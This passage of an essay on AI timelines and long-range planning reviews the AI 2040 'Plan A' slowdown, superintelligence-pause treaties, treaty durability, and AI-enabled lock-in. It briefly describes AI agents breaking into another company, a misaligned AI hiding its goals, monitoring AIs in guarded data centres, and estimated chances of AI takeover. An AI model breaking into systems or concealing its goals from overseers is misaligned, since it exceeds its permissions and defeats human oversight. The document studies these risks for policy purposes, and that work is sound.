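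Sarma and colleagues would base different policies on different evidence. Officials should tighten security when an AI system first shows a dangerous ability, before its developer releases it. They can adjust support for workers in response to actual job losses, but only if they have already set up the benefits and training schemes, which takes years. The review expresses doubt about triggers that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other tests that once seemed distant, and no single result changed policy much.

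No investment is useful on every timeline. An institute that takes five years to recruit its staff does little good if AI arrives in two, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their preparations would come too late on the shortest credible timelines. They treat this as a reason to hurry, but it is also a reason to start with whatever works soonest. For instance, a government could move experienced engineers into a small testing team within months while it trains their successors.

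### AI expectations as a cause of short-term thinking

Some people think that expecting superintelligence is damaging long-term planning. In *2025 letter*, an annual essay that compares Silicon Valley with the Chinese Communist Party, Dan Wang complains that talk of AI makes people "obsessively short term". They lose interest in the problems of the next five or ten years because they expect superintelligence to have changed everything by then. At one party in San Francisco, someone told him not to worry about the future of manufacturing because AI would solve it, and at another he heard the same about climate change.

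The people at those parties needed to believe both that superintelligence will come in time and that it will solve the problem when it does. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance of the first and, if that happens, a 70% chance of the second. The chance that AI solves the problem is then only 42%, so people will more likely than not have to deal with it themselves. Even on the highest estimate from the AI Futures Project, there is a 35% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will not exist before 2028, which is far too high for anyone to ignore the 2030s.

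Wang's clearest policy example is America's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. If the contest over AI will end within a few years, it hardly matters that the restrictions push Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Forethought's essay contains the same worry, since by 2035 China would have had thirteen years to build up its industry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the restrictions do 10 units of good if transformative AI arrives within five years and 6 units of harm if it comes later. On average, they would do 2.8 units of harm at Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, but 4.4 units of good at a 65% chance. An official who keeps the policy should be able to say how likely early arrival has to be for the restrictions to do more good than harm.

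Wang also remarks that effective altruists used to insist on thinking about the very long run, but many now worry about AI in the next year. This is less of a contradiction than he suggests, since concern for the long run can be a reason to choose near-term work. People who think this way are likely to neglect the problems in between, which matter a great deal in 2035 but seem neither urgent nor permanent.

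Wang's evidence comes from conversations in one unusual city, and he doesn't measure whether anyone has cut a budget or cancelled a plan. Not all governments have stopped planning. Britain's Parliament passed its carbon budget for 2038 to 2042 in June 2026, when several well-known forecasters already expected AGI before 2038. Wang's complaint is more convincing as a description of people who work on AI, and Ord has a similar concern about them. He suspects that those who work on AI risk are betting on AI arriving early rather than just hedging against it, though he isn't sure because nobody can see everything they are working on.

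Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people to AI, which may speed it up. Moore's Law, the observation that chips improve at a steady rate, had a similar effect because chip firms used it as a target. If investors build AI faster because they expect it soon, and people neglect slow safety work for the same reason, there will be less time to prepare and more of that time will be wasted.

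### Vague dates and accountability

The opposite complaint is that promises about AI are too vague to check. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes "deep hype", in which companies and investors promise to transform civilisation at an undefined time. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but nobody can show that a promise without a date or a clear meaning has failed, so its promoters can keep attracting money and attention. He thinks this also helps them resist democratic regulation.

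His paper is theoretical and relies on statements by prominent people in the industry, so it cannot show how much investment depends on vagueness. Some promoters have also given dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. According to TechBullion, Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026. Giving a date doesn't make promoters accountable if they can miss it and name another.

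A prediction with an undefined term is as hard to check as one without a date. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next twelve months in his annual State of AI Report, and the last was "AGI 2027". He judged that two of the previous year's ten predictions were right, five partly right and three wrong. But Lee points out that Benaich hasn't defined AGI, so he won't be able to check this one in a year's time.

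The AI Futures Project has done better. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numbers in their scenario with what had happened and found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They assessed their own predictions, and different ways of combining them gave results from 58% to 84%. Still, they had published claims precise enough for critics to check.

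The title of AI 2027 made the forecast's uncertainty harder to convey. The forecast gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but its median dates were somewhat later. Ord expects that if 2027 passes uneventfully, many people will decide the whole idea was wrong, including people who know the scenario only from news reports that treated it as a firm prediction.

A wide forecast avoids that problem but is hard to prove wrong. Ord's 80% interval runs from 2029 to 2126, so almost nothing that happens in his lifetime could contradict it. Such a forecast is reasonable for someone deciding what to work on, but less so for a company that wants public money or exemption from a rule. Observers can still test parts of it. Suppose Ord gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years and somebody else gives 65%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.42, and if it does,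 they are 0.64 and 0.12. One event proves little, so forecasters also need to predict smaller steps, such as the share of research that AI companies will have automated by a certain date.

The condition in the newest forecasts also needs a careful definition. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they call for one. If AI companies pause for six months in 2027 and no automated researcher appears that year, the group and its critics could disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met. To settle the argument, they would have to agree beforehand how long a pause counts as substantial.

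## What would a plan for AI lasting decades contain?

A few groups want governments to decide when superintelligence arrives, while most forecasters try to predict the date. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by AI Futures Project in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project calls this course Plan A and says it is recommending it, not predicting it.

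They present the plan as a story with a chapter for each period, because they think most AI proposals prove unworkable once somebody works out in detail how they would succeed. They assume the American government makes good choices throughout, but they try to have everyone else behave realistically, so China cheats when it would benefit.

### Plan A, year by year

The agreement comes in 2029, after an American election in which AI is the biggest issue. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept because its leaders share many of the same fears about AI and, since they are losing the race, a tie would suit them.

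Neither country trusts the other, so they begin with chips, which are hard to hide. Training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories make them. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the procedure, which starts with companies declaring their chips if they have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the chips of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's total, a share worth about $18m. They search satellite images for undeclared data centres, and governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands over the remaining chips.

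By the end of 2029, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Alexander's figure is 1.5%. Companies stop training new models for that year but can keep running existing ones.

Training resumes in 2030, and new chips go only to data centres that both countries' auditors can enter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that data centres that answer customers' questions would stay as private as they are today, but companies would have to publish what they do in those that train new models. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes him as wanting to reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. He expects this openness to help outside scientists spot dangerous methods, to stop a company from hiding a political agenda in its chatbot, and to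 let companies in other countries catch up.

The two governments also cap how capable new models may be, and they raise the cap together. In 2035 it reaches the level of the best human experts in every field, and they hold it there. At that level, people can still keep AIs inside guarded data centres, where other AIs and people monitor them. The authors don't expect these safeguards to work on a superintelligence. During the pause, vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want.

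Life would change rapidly even during this delay. The American economy would grow by about 50% in 2032, and governments would later limit growth to one doubling a year. According to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036–37. Hamamoto puts the figure at 17% in 2038. The government would charge companies for permits to use computing power and robots, and share most of the money among American adults.

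In 2040 regulators loosen the limits and companies cautiously resume work towards superintelligence. By then people trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over a few things, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons, but elected politicians still make policy. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs asked for that long.

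The plan also covers what happens if the deal collapses. By the mid-2030s the world has far more computing power than in 2029, so a new race would be faster. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this stock of chips "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, a last step to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2029 might take five or six weeks.

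Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could trigger switches that destroy the new data centres. In case the switches fail, China would build its data centres in Canada and the United States its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize them. The owners would presumably wreck the chips rather than lose them. That would return both countries to roughly the computing power they started with, ideally without firing missiles at each other. Kyle Corbitt, a critic Zvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is an easy target.

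### Shorter and longer delays

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for much less in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for "an extra year or two". He would put independent evaluators inside AI companies, have the industry coordinate its pace, and then seek cooperation between countries. Kokotajlo doubts that this is enough time. He thinks developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes to restart a training run. He also thinks a misaligned AI might hide its goals until it was too late. Even a decade probably wouldn't be enough, he thinks, if only humans did the research.

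*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 proposal by Andrea Miotti and other campaigners, calls for governments to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would use the time to build international institutions and learn how to develop powerful AI under human control.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, has no fixed end date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to halt progress until people can build superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. Developers could not use more than 10^24 calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in total to train a model, and would need approval and monitoring above 10^22. Anyone who owned the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in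 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

If an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a permitted set of 16 would take a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the banned level. Someone secretly training a model on such a set could therefore do some work that needs approval, but could not quickly train anything above the banned level. The treaty would also prohibit research towards superintelligence, because better methods would make a permitted amount of training more dangerous.

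Scher and colleagues want the treaty to cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They accept that under the treaty the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and there would be some risk of authoritarian control. They also admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign it.

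Plan S, for "shut it all down", is the alternative in *AI 2040* closest to this treaty. It would stop progress in the most advanced models for at least a few years, and some supporters want the pause to last more than 25 years.

| Proposal | Delay | What developers could do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | 1–2 years | Improve models more slowly |
| Plan A | About 10 years | Improve models up to the level of top human experts |
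| *A Narrow Path* | 20 years | Build models within limits set by regulators |
| Scher and colleagues | Potentially decades | Use existing models and train small ones |
| Plan S | From a few years to more than 25 | Use existing models |

*AI 2040* calls Plan S a serious proposal, and one co-author wrote in a forum discussion that it might be better than Plan A. The paper prefers Plan A because it expects a complete halt to be unstable and unpopular. People are more likely to keep an agreement that makes them richer every year.

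Critics of that choice say the extra time would be useful. One forum commenter wants to use it to make people more intelligent, by genetic or other means, so that wiser people can decide what to do about AI. An author replied that raising the whole world's intelligence by the suggested amount is very unlikely even in 60 years, and that a few brilliant people might build superintelligence faster.

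Eli Lifland, another of the authors, has estimated how Plan A compares with three alternatives that don't need an agreement with China. Hamamoto reports his figures, which assume that the government begins each plan in early 2029:

| Plan | From automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
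| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% |
| C: the leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other three. Time is only part of his reason. Plan C takes only about five weeks longer than Plan D, but he thinks it raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 percentage points, so most of that gain must come from how hard people work on safety. Even under Plan A, he estimates a 28% chance of takeover, and Kokotajlo has put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

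### Why stop at decades?

Alexander gives four reasons to plan for a delay of decades and not centuries, even though a longer delay might help more. The most important is that the agreement would probably not last that long. He points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, until Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. He adds that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

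The record largely supports him. The two nuclear treaties were in force for 15 years each, with a gap of 14 months between them. On-site inspections under New START lasted only nine years, because they stopped in March 2020 with the pandemic and never resumed. The Iran deal took effect in January 2016, and the United States left in May 2018, although international inspectors reported that Iran was still keeping to the main limits. Even verification good enough to expose cheating can't stop a new government from leaving a deal it dislikes. An AI agreement signed in 2029 would have to survive two American presidential elections before 2040.

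| Agreement | In force | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | 30 | The US withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | 31 | The US withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 | Expired on schedule |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 15 | Expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | 2 | The US withdrew |

The five agreements in the table operated for a combined 93 years before ending, which implies a 5.4% chance of ending each year. At that rate an agreement has a 58% chance of lasting ten years, 33% of lasting twenty, and 6% of lasting fifty. This is too pessimistic, because the table contains only agreements that have ended. Adding the Antarctic Treaty, in force since 1961, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lowers the annual rate to 2.3% and raises the chance of lasting fifty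 years to 31%. But countries gave up little by leaving Antarctica alone, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the main nuclear powers keep their weapons. Under Plan A, the two leading countries would have to restrain themselves, so the 5.4% rate is probably the better guide.

Companies' own promises seem no more durable. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Semafor reported in February 2026, about two and a half years later, that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One case can't show how often companies break such promises, but it does show the problem with a pledge that one company makes alone. If its rivals carry on, the company that stops falls behind and may make nobody safer. That supports Amodei's call for coordination, and it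 gives reason to doubt that even his short delay would work without enforcement.

Alexander also worries that a long delay would give cheats time to catch up. If China had hidden 1.5% of its computing power, it could use those chips to train a secret military AI. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, a project with one sixty-seventh of the computing power would need about seven years to do what an open project does in one. In the AI Futures Project's own model, the danger comes after more than a decade. Either way, the countries would need to achieve what they wanted from the agreement before a secret project could catch up.

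Training a given model also takes fewer chips over time, which would eventually make inspections useless. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the number halves every year, about a hundred chips would be enough after ten years, and inspectors could not hope to find every university or warehouse with that many. Reaching that point would take twenty years if the number halved every two years, and forty if it halved every four. Governments could slow this progress further, but Alexander fears that stopping it completely would need authoritarian measures or a general slowdown in economic growth.

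Finally, other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue during the delay, and advanced AI might help prevent them. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would allow a longer wait than the other three, though not centuries.

These arguments all concern a pause that people have to maintain themselves. Once trusted AIs control the most dangerous weapons and can enforce the agreement, he sees much less reason to hurry. But by that point in the scenario, people have given AIs so much control that they could no longer shut all the AIs down. The plan therefore replaces the risk that an agreement collapses with the risk that people have trusted the wrong AIs, which would be much harder to undo.

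### How long should a delay last?

A simple model combines these considerations. In the model, superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if people build it now, and research during a delay of *t* years reduces that risk to 0.3 × *e*^(−*t*/*T*). Here *T* is the number of years the research takes to cut the risk to 37% of its original level, or 11%. Each year of delay also adds a risk *b* from everything else.

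total risk = 0.3 × *e*^(−*t*/*T*) + *b* × *t*

It is worth waiting another year as long as that year lowers the AI risk by more than *b*. The reductions shrink over time, and they equal *b* when

*t* = *T* × ln(0.3/(*bT*))

If *bT* is 0.3 or more, even the first year of delay adds more risk than it removes, and the best delay is zero.

| Delay | *T* = 10, *b* = 0.2% | *T* = 100, *b* = 0.01% | *T* = 200, *b* = 0.2% |
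|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 years | 25% | 29% | 30% |
| 10 years | 13% | 27% | 31% |
| 27 years | 7% | 23% | 32% |
| 100 years | 20% | 12% | 38% |
| Best delay | 27 years | 340 years | None |

With fast research (*T* = 10), most of the benefit of delay comes in the first two decades, and a century of delay is much worse than 27 years. The second column shows that a plan for centuries requires slow research and very low risk from everything else. If other risks were 0.2% a year instead of 0.01%, the best delay with *T* = 100 would fall from 340 years to 41, and that delay would reduce the total risk only from 30% to 28%.

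Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* put existential risks other than AI at about 0.07% a year. If research is slow (*T* = 100), that implies a delay of about 150 years. So the risk from other disasters doesn't by itself rule out a delay of more than a century.

The fragility of agreements is a much stronger reason for a shorter delay. Suppose an agreement has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse brings back the full 30% risk. That adds 0.6 percentage points a year to the risk from waiting. The best delay with fast research (*T* = 10, *b* = 0.2%) then falls from 27 years to 13, and at a 5% chance of collapse it falls to six. With slow research (*T* = 100), no delay is worthwhile. If people retained enough of what they had learned that a collapse brought back only half the risk, the best delay with fast research and a 2% chance of collapse would be 18 years instead of 13.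 A planner who wants a longer delay should therefore work first on making agreements last.

Nobody knows *T*, and the model uses a smooth curve only for convenience. Researchers might make no progress for thirty years and then solve the problem in one, or discover that they can't solve it at all. The model also leaves out the people who would have benefited if superintelligence had arrived sooner.

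### Lives lost by waiting

Delaying superintelligence would also delay its benefits, the largest of which might be an end to disease and ageing. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, each year of delay would mean losing 0.7% of the people alive. Adding these deaths to the model's other risks cuts the best delay from 27 years to 12 with fast research, and from 340 years to zero with slow research (*T* = 100, *b* = 0.01%).

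The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this trade-off in a 2026 paper on the best timing for superintelligence. He considers only people who already exist and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. For them, even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting, because they will all die anyway without a cure for ageing. On many of his assumptions, the best course is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

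Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Someone who also counts the trillions of people who might live later would give the 0.7% a year very little weight. But many people support a delay for the sake of those already alive, and Bostrom's argument gives them a serious reason to keep the delay short.

Alexander replies that Plan A would deliver most of the benefits during the delay. Expert-level AIs could do medical research throughout the late 2030s, and he imagines cures for cancer in 2035. If he is right, waiting for superintelligence loses far less than 0.7% a year. Scher and colleagues can't use the same defence, because their treaty would stop progress before AI became good enough to automate AI research, and probably well before it could cure most diseases. Plan A's pause begins later, so fewer lives would be lost, but people would have to live alongside more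 dangerous AIs while it lasted.

### Could better methods get around the controls?

Chip controls may not be enough if somebody discovers a much more efficient way to train AI. One forum commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement predicts that researchers will probably publish a method that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and make sharing it a crime.

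Plan A's authors replied that the plan already tries to slow the search for better methods. Its rules favour progress through larger training runs because governments can switch off a data centre but can't recall a published idea. The authors also fear that secrecy would stop the public from judging the risks. Another commenter noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew about an extremely efficient method, each could run it without the other finding out.

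How serious this problem is depends on whether small experiments can produce big improvements. One participant estimates, without giving evidence, that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power. A reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that sudden leaps with little computing power have been rare. This is somewhat reassuring for a ten-year plan, but much less so for a fifty-year one.

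Plan A would also make a leap more dangerous, because companies would have to publish the new method and the world would have far more chips to run it on. A commenter who prefers a longer delay suggests the reverse, severely limiting the supply of chips while letting research on methods continue. He thinks this alone could provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. It would also leave fewer chips available for rapid progress if the agreement collapsed, but it would give up much of the economic growth that is supposed to keep countries in the agreement.

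### Would governments ever agree?

The people who wrote Plan A think it probably won't happen. Hamamoto reports that five of them put its chances between 3% and 15%, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He was also encouraged when about a thousand employees of AI companies signed a petition saying that governments should be able to slow AI down, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably.

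One reader of Astral Codex Ten called the scenario fantasy and asked which American president could win enough trust from both parties to make such a deal. Another critic, commenting on the announcement of Plan A, thinks it overlooks a simpler policy. If voters become frightened of AI companies, a candidate could promise to nationalize them, which is easier to explain than a treaty and has precedents in American law. But government ownership would concentrate power in the way that Plan A is meant to avoid.

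Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the right policy even if the audience probably won't listen. In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until China agrees, but he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Ryan Greenblatt, another author, argues that a partial or poorly run version of the plan would still help, as long as it included verification and openness about research.

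An unlikely plan can be worth promoting if it would help enough. By Lifland's figures, replacing a race with Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 47 percentage points. Making Plan A one percentage point more likely, and a race one point less likely, would therefore reduce the risk of takeover by about half a point, a large effect for a political campaign. But someone who thinks a race carries only a 5% risk of takeover would expect at most about a tenth of that reduction.

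Other critics reject the plan's assumptions about AI. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Zvi accepts that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose Plan A. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, expects humans and AIs who work on alignment together to reach wrong answers and press on anyway, so he thinks Plan A would probably fail as written. He still sees some value in trying it, since the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

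Equipment for checking what happens inside data centres would be useful under nearly all these proposals. Alexander says it would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at less than $10bn and say the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Governments could pay for it now without agreeing on how long a delay should last, so that they don't spend the first year or two of a deal waiting for it.

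## What would a plan for AI lasting centuries contain?

Advanced AI could bring a century's worth of new technology in far less than the hundred years that a hundred-year plan normally assumes. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably produce a century of progress in less than ten years. A plan paced to the developments people expect by 2126 would then be out of date within a decade of that AI's arrival.

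### How a century could fit into ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse use an economic model of research that fits on one line:

growth in technology = *α* × *S*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *S* is the world's total research effort, *A* is how advanced technology already is, and *α* is a constant. The exponent *λ* accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At their value of 0.75, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 68%. The exponent *β* accounts for discoveries getting harder. At their value of 2.4, once technology is twice as advanced, the same effort produces about a fifth as much growth.

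The number of researchers grows by about 4% a year, which in the long run gives technological growth of 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. After a century at that rate, technology is about 3.5 times as advanced. Reaching that level in ten years requires growth ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump 21.5-fold (10^(1/0.75)), then grow by 40% a year to keep up as discoveries get harder, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold.

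AI could supply far more than that. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the amount of research work AI could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold and the number of chips companies had was growing 2.5-fold. Their conservative scenario assumes fivefold annual growth once AI matches the world's human researchers. Over a decade, that would multiply AI research work ten-million-fold, enough in their model for more than 300 years of progress.

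The weakest assumption is that more thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else. Drug trials take time no matter how clever the researchers are, and physicists need accelerators. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still well within their scenario. In a footnote they try a harsher model, in which every tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to growth. The ten-million-fold increase then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially since this model leaves out the fact that discoveries get harder. Growth would also reach 19.6% only at the end of the decade, so if effort rose steadily, the ten years would contain about seventy years of progress.

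A plan reviewed every ten years could not keep up with either seventy or three hundred years of progress in a decade, so the difference hardly matters to a planner. Whether and when a large acceleration happens matters much more. The compressed decade begins only after AI matches human research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse thought fairly likely within ten or twenty years. METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic covers only one company's work on AI, so it is weak evidence about medicine or physics.

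If AI sped up events, people would still think at the same speed. At ten times the pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the years from 1925 to 2025 awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Meanwhile, oaks would grow and nuclear waste would decay at their usual rates, so a long-term plan for AI would need a different schedule from one for a forest. Planners can tie reviews of AI policy to events instead of dates. One trigger MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest is AI taking over half the work of machine-learning researchers.

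### What can wait for superintelligence

One argument for limiting AI planning to alignment is that if superintelligence has the wrong goals, nothing else we prepare will matter, and if it has the right ones, it can solve the remaining problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in spending decades searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon search much faster.

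They would start work now on problems that will arrive before AI can help, or that will be too late to solve by then. They would also work on anything that makes good AI advice available sooner, such as changing the rules that stop civil servants from using the best models.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding new medicines | Mostly | AI will soon make today's efforts look small |
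| Nanotechnology | Mostly, though a few people should study it | It will probably come late in the acceleration |
| People using AI to seize power | No | They could act before superintelligence exists, and would then control it |
| Claims to resources in space | No | The first country to arrive may become too strong to challenge |

A coup is the clearest example. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. A leader with loyal automated forces would need the consent of far fewer people, and AI well short of superintelligence might be enough to make this possible. Nobody could then ask a later, wiser AI to restore the old constitution, because that AI would belong to the people who had carried out the coup.

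Rivals may also be willing to share power only while neither knows who will win. Suppose a country values controlling a fifth of the world's resources at 70 and controlling all of them at 100. Before the outcome is known, it should sign a deal that guarantees it a fifth, because a one-in-five chance of everything is worth only 20 to it. Once it has won, keeping the deal would leave it with 70 instead of 100. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and the record of arms treaties suggests the same. Early agreement therefore helps only if the parties also build some way to enforce it.

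The case for early rules about space rests on the scale of its resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's output, so whoever industrialises the rest of the solar system could dominate everyone else without using force. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits that would apply only if an intelligence explosion began or the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's. They would also require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. This would postpone the question of who gets which star until people had better advice, and governments might agree to it now because none of them can yet reach other stars. The rule might not restrain a country with an overwhelming lead, but a clear breach of international law would give other countries a reason to act while they still could.

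### Could AI make a decision permanent?

Old plans fail partly because the people who made them die and their successors want something else. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this cause of failure. They claim that with AGI, people could preserve a detailed set of values without losing any information and build institutions of AI systems that faithfully pursue those values. They also claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps trillions.

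Judges can't always tell from a written constitution what its drafters would have thought of a case they never imagined, but they could ask an AI that stored the drafters' values. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court had to interpret the Constitution. Engineers could keep copies of the AI in many places and use error correction, which repairs damaged data from spare information stored with it, so that no local accident could destroy the values.

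It is harder to make sure that working AI systems keep those values as they learn. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version for important decisions, since it has had no experiences that could change it. They also suggest having many systems judge a question separately and following the majority. If five systems each make a mistake 1% of the time, the majority will be wrong only about once in 100,000 decisions. This assumes the mistakes are independent, and voting won't help if all five misread a principle in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues add that a very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from any argument that might change their values, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

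An institution has an even chance of lasting a million years only if its risk of ending in any given year is about one in 1.4 million. For arms treaties that have ended, the annual risk was about one in 19. No human organisation has come close to the lower figure, so the claim that an AI institution could last that long depends entirely on AI working differently from people.

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes several other ways early choices might last. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design successors who share their beliefs. Once people have invented nearly everything they can, new technology will no longer upset the existing order. Star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles them first could keep them.

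He also argues that leaders don't have to plan for permanence from the beginning. Those who secure ten years in power might use them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage is twice as long as the last and they have a 90% chance of staying in power through each one, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or 10,230 years. If they instead had a 90% chance of staying in power through each decade, their chance of lasting that long would be practically zero. The argument therefore depends on power becoming steadily safer to hold, which has rarely been true of past regimes.

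The results of Tarsney's model depended on how often later events cancel the effects of today's actions, and AI that enforces old decisions could make such cancellations much rarer. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) concludes that people can shape the long-term future through values, institutions and the distribution of power, as well as by preventing existential catastrophes. MacAskill guesses, without offering a calculation, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

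The argument combines claims that engineers could test with claims about what people will want:

| Premise | Type | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| AI can store detailed values without loss | Technical | Very little, once AGI exists |
| Developers can give AI the values they intend | Technical | Nobody solves alignment |
| AI systems keep those values as they learn | Technical | They all drift in the same direction |
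| One group or coalition dominates the world, or rivals agree to a joint system | Political | Power stays divided and the rivals don't trust each other |
| Those in charge want to fix their values for good | Political | They prefer to be able to change their minds |

Finnveden and colleagues defend the technical premises and mostly leave the political ones open. They say perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution that they couldn't later change themselves. MacAskill thinks some people will, since rulers have so often used purges to suppress rival beliefs. His examples show that many rulers want to stay in power and crush dissent, which is a much weaker wish than wanting to bind themselves for a million years. Escape velocity partly makes up for this difference, because a series of rulers who each want another decade in power could produce the same result.

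The evidence is thin on both sides, because nobody has built institutions like these. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a blogger whose earlier series of essays relied on lock-in called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues supply much of the missing detail, but they are still reasoning about machines that don't exist. Even a 5% chance that one group's values become permanent, though, would be reason enough for planners to keep armies and police from coming under the control of a single AI system.

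### The long reflection

If people may soon be able to make permanent choices, they might want to wait until they know what to choose. Toby Ord and MacAskill have both proposed a long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is worth aiming for before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. In Ord's version, the reflection comes after humanity has reached existential security.

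*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several suggested lengths for the long reflection: "centuries (or more)" from Ord, perhaps tens of thousands of years from Greaves and her colleagues, and perhaps a million from MacAskill in 2018. A definition that Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* allows that people may have enhanced their own intelligence, which might shorten the process.

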